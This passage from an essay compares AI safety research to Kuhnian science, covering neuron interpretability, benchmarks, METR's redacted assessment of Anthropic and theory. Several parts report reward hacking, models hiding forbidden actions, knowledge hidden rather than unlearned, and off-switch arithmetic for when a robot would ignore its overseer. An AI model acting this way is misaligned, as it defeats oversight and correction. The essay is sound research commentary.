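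Other researchers took up the problem even though it had no leaderboard. Some studied what changes inside the model, and others tested whether other kinds of training had similar effects. Højmark and colleagues cite later studies in which models that had learned to cheat for reward also misbehaved on unrelated prompts. None of this has produced a crisis in Kuhn's sense, and researchers still train models in much the same way. But they now have a good reason to check a model's general behaviour after teaching it something narrow.

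### Can anyone read a neuron?

Interpretability researchers have argued for years about what to study inside a neural network. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a unit that produces a single number, its activation, for each piece of text or image. Early researchers found some neurons that responded to recognisable things and others that responded to seemingly unrelated things. The most famous of the latter responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

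The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that is right, studying individual neurons is mostly a waste of time. Many researchers instead trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe the first network's activity using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

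#### Cammarata's reversal

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the old view. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit like it.

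This resembles a dispute over a paradigm in Kuhn's narrow sense more than anything on a leaderboard does. Researchers learned from a few famous examples what problem they had (tangled neurons) and what a solution would look like (a method of untangling them). If those examples were wrong, much careful work may have gone into an unnecessary step.

Cammarata's experiments are better evidence than his change of mind. He retrained an old image network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would lead us to expect them to mix unrelated things together.

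He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. He had left such a number out, but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without one, and asked readers not to optimise it.

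#### The replies

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), names three findings that would have shown neurons to be a hopeless basis for interpretation: that individual neurons have no identifiable role, that they respond to things no short description covers, or that a description can't predict when they fire. Tigges and colleagues report that none of these was generally true of the model they tested. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its specialised sections, the model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Using their written descriptions of neurons, another model could also distinguish passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That test isn't very demanding, since random text is often nothing like what makes a particular neuron fire.

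In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an outside group then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text but many more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the total rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This is a strong objection to any claim that large models are easy to understand as a whole, but a much weaker one to Cammarata's claim about what each neuron does, which the group says it will test next.

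Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but both times the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

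So a neuron can have several functions by one reasonable definition and only one by another. Researchers can't choose between the definitions by collecting more data, but they can ask which one helps them predict or change what a model does.

Shone and Dunlap's *Part 2* describes one such test. Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and check their success with the cybersecurity questions in the WMDP benchmark. Shone and Dunlap examined neurons and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A benchmark score can't show this difference, because the model gets the questions wrong in either case.

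Readable explanations are not enough, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Several interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives, a strict standard that doesn't require ranking the methods.

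### Should interpretability have benchmarks?

In 2024 the researcher Lucius Bushnaq complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost so much information that replacing part of a model's activity with an autoencoder's version usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, broadly agreed, replying that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

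Two benchmarks released the following year were meant to fix this. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures and found that doing better on the usual measures did not reliably make an autoencoder more useful. One design scored slightly worse on those measures but was much better at separating different concepts. The single number that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend could easily have hidden this finding.

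*MIB*, by Mueller and colleagues (2025), compares a wider range of methods. One part tests whether a method can find the pieces of a network that perform a task, and the other tests whether it can find where the network stores an intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition. On the second part, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw coordinates of the network's internal state. This result is broadly in line with Cammarata's essay, which appeared more than a year later, though the coordinates are not quite the same as the neurons he studied.

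Whether these benchmarks fixed a standard too early depends on what they let researchers compare. MIB included a simple alternative to autoencoders, so researchers could discover that autoencoders added nothing. SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with one another. If Cammarata is right, it has been ranking methods for separating features that were not very mixed together. A researcher who spent 2025 trying to improve their SAEBench scores would have had little reason to ask whether to use autoencoders at all.

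Both seem to have done more good than harm so far. They exposed weak measures and disappointing methods, and neither has stopped researchers from changing the questions they ask. The risk would be greater if conferences came to expect every interpretability paper to report better scores on them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction for other reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, and now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Another is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. These researchers are becoming more like Kuhn's doctors, who have to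 work on whatever problems arise.

They will also judge their work differently. An explanation of why a model attacked a website is good if it identifies a cause that the developers can change, and changing it stops the behavior. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field originally hoped, among other things, to anticipate problems in models not yet built. That is much harder to check, and a team planning 18 months ahead may leave it to others.

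### Inspectors inside the company

From August to October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

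METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The calculations behind this give a fairly wide range:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing those scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
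| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The assessment uses benchmarks, but they don't determine its answer. METR reached "about twice" by judgment, because no formula combines interviews, staffing data and a range of 1.1 to 2.9. It also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed about 80% and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

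This looks a lot like what Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation, in which experts weigh many kinds of evidence and argue about what it means. But organic evaluation also needs a wider community that can read the evidence, try to use the result and dispute it, and the arrangement has trouble meeting that need.

#### What redaction removes

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

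The reason may be a good one, even from the standpoint of safety. However, METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders could reasonably have trusted METR to report a simple count correctly, but conclusions from ambiguous evidence depend mostly on interpretation, which outsiders can't check.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. She wants outside investigators to act like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. In her view, readers should have to trust that investigators aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust their judgment on every difficult question. She adds that without the evidence, it is hard to tell whether an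 evaluator is tough or friendly.

The November assessment falls well short of Cotra's standard, through no obvious fault of METR's. Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Even so, inside access revealed something that public scrutiny could not have. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below twofold, and it described a speed-up of more than twofold as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

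In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that a February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR is evidently willing to contradict Anthropic in public. Such reviews can overturn a company's claim about itself, which is less than overturning a scientific framework but may matter more to a regulator.

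Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the arrangement by arguing that some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. OpenAI has made similar agreements. In November 2026 it named four embedded assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), who work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

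Several of these organisations could partly make up for the missing peer review. A second team could examine the same private evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion, and publish its own estimate. If METR said 2 and the other team said 1.2, readers would learn that the teams disagree about what the evidence shows, without seeing the evidence themselves. Agreement would be less informative, because the people qualified to do this work know one another and have often collaborated. Apollo, for example, ran the reward-seeking experiments with OpenAI.

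### Theory and its assumptions

On December 3, 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple invented case shows why this might happen. Suppose that a model practises 10,000 times. With 10 kinds of task, it practises each kind 1,000 times, which is plenty to learn a separate trick for each. With 1,000 kinds, it practises each only 10 times. A strategy that works on everything, such as guessing what the grader wants, gets reinforced up to 10,000 times in both cases. Variety therefore weakens the competition. (So would a general habit of doing what users want, which is why the framework doesn't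 make a bad outcome certain.)

Researchers could test this prediction by training some copies of a model on a narrow set of tasks and others on a varied set, using the same computing power, and measuring their grader gaps. If the gap were no larger after varied training, the prediction would fail, and they would have to look for a mistake in the theory, the measure or the experiment.

Other theorists study idealised agents that may not resemble any existing system. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), asks when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Let *U* be how good the action would be for the person, which the robot doesn't know exactly, and let E stand for the average over the possibilities. If the person always judges correctly, the values of the options are:

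act: E[U]

switch off: 0

let the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

Letting the person decide can never be worth less than acting or not acting, since the person allows the action exactly when it is good. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 8.

If the person decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, letting them decide is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. When *e* is more than a third, this is less than 4, and a robot would do better by its own estimate to ignore the person. A robot certain that the action was good would have no reason to defer to anyone who ever made mistakes.

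Here the theorist chooses the problem, and a proof settles whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether a real system is uncertain in the right way or maximises anything at all. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that a robot can fail to obey people if it has mistaken assumptions about what they might want. No experiment refuted the original theorem, but Carey's examples made it a much weaker basis for confidence that a robot would let people shut it down. They also showed that theorists can correct one another with counterexamples, without a dataset.

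### The same models, the same laboratories

A sceptic could say that most of this is ordinary machine learning without the benchmarks. Højmark and colleagues used an OpenAI model, standard training methods and automatic scoring. Betley and colleagues had a language model grade the answers. Arora, Wu and colleagues presented *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, their case for neurons, at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. Even Cammarata describes his preferred way of working as "rapid normal science". According to METR's home page, AI companies give it access to and free use of their models, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment.

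Most of this is true, but the tools and workplaces have spread much further than the standard of success:

| Kind of work | Tools | Standard of success | Choice of problems | Venues and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | Inherited | Comparison cases that rule out other explanations | From arguments about risk, if current models allow a test | Largely inherited |
| Interpretability | Inherited, including some benchmarks | Disputed: prediction, practical use or benchmark scores | From theories of how networks work, and lately from incidents | Largely inherited |
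| Assessment with inside access | Benchmark scores, as one kind of evidence | Expert judgement | From questions about a company's risks | Mostly separate |
| Theory | Few | Proof, and sometimes a correct prediction | From theorists, who favour what they can analyse | Partly inherited |

The sceptic's better point is that these results are hard to compare. The grader gap depends on documents about a fictional version of OpenAI's leadership, so another company would have to write its own documents, and a 78-point gap at that company might not mean the same thing. Cammarata and inneratom-ai both discuss whether models are "clean", but one means that each neuron has a single function and the other means that a model needs few neurons at a time. METR's figure compares Anthropic with its own past, on Anthropic's index, so it can't be used to tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI is moving faster.

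Shared tests would help with all of these. The exchange over neurons shows their value, because Tigges and colleagues described their procedure clearly enough that outside researchers repeated it on 23 models within three weeks and found a limit in the original result. That is close to the frictionless reproducibility that Donoho admires.

But nobody needed to rank the 23 models, because Inneratom-ai wanted to know how the number of neurons changes with size. Researchers can share models, code and procedures, and agree to try every method on a random network, without agreeing that the highest score wins. They would lose some of the speed that competition brings. They would also have to keep persuading one another that a result matters, which is slow and depends heavily on who gets to see the evidence.
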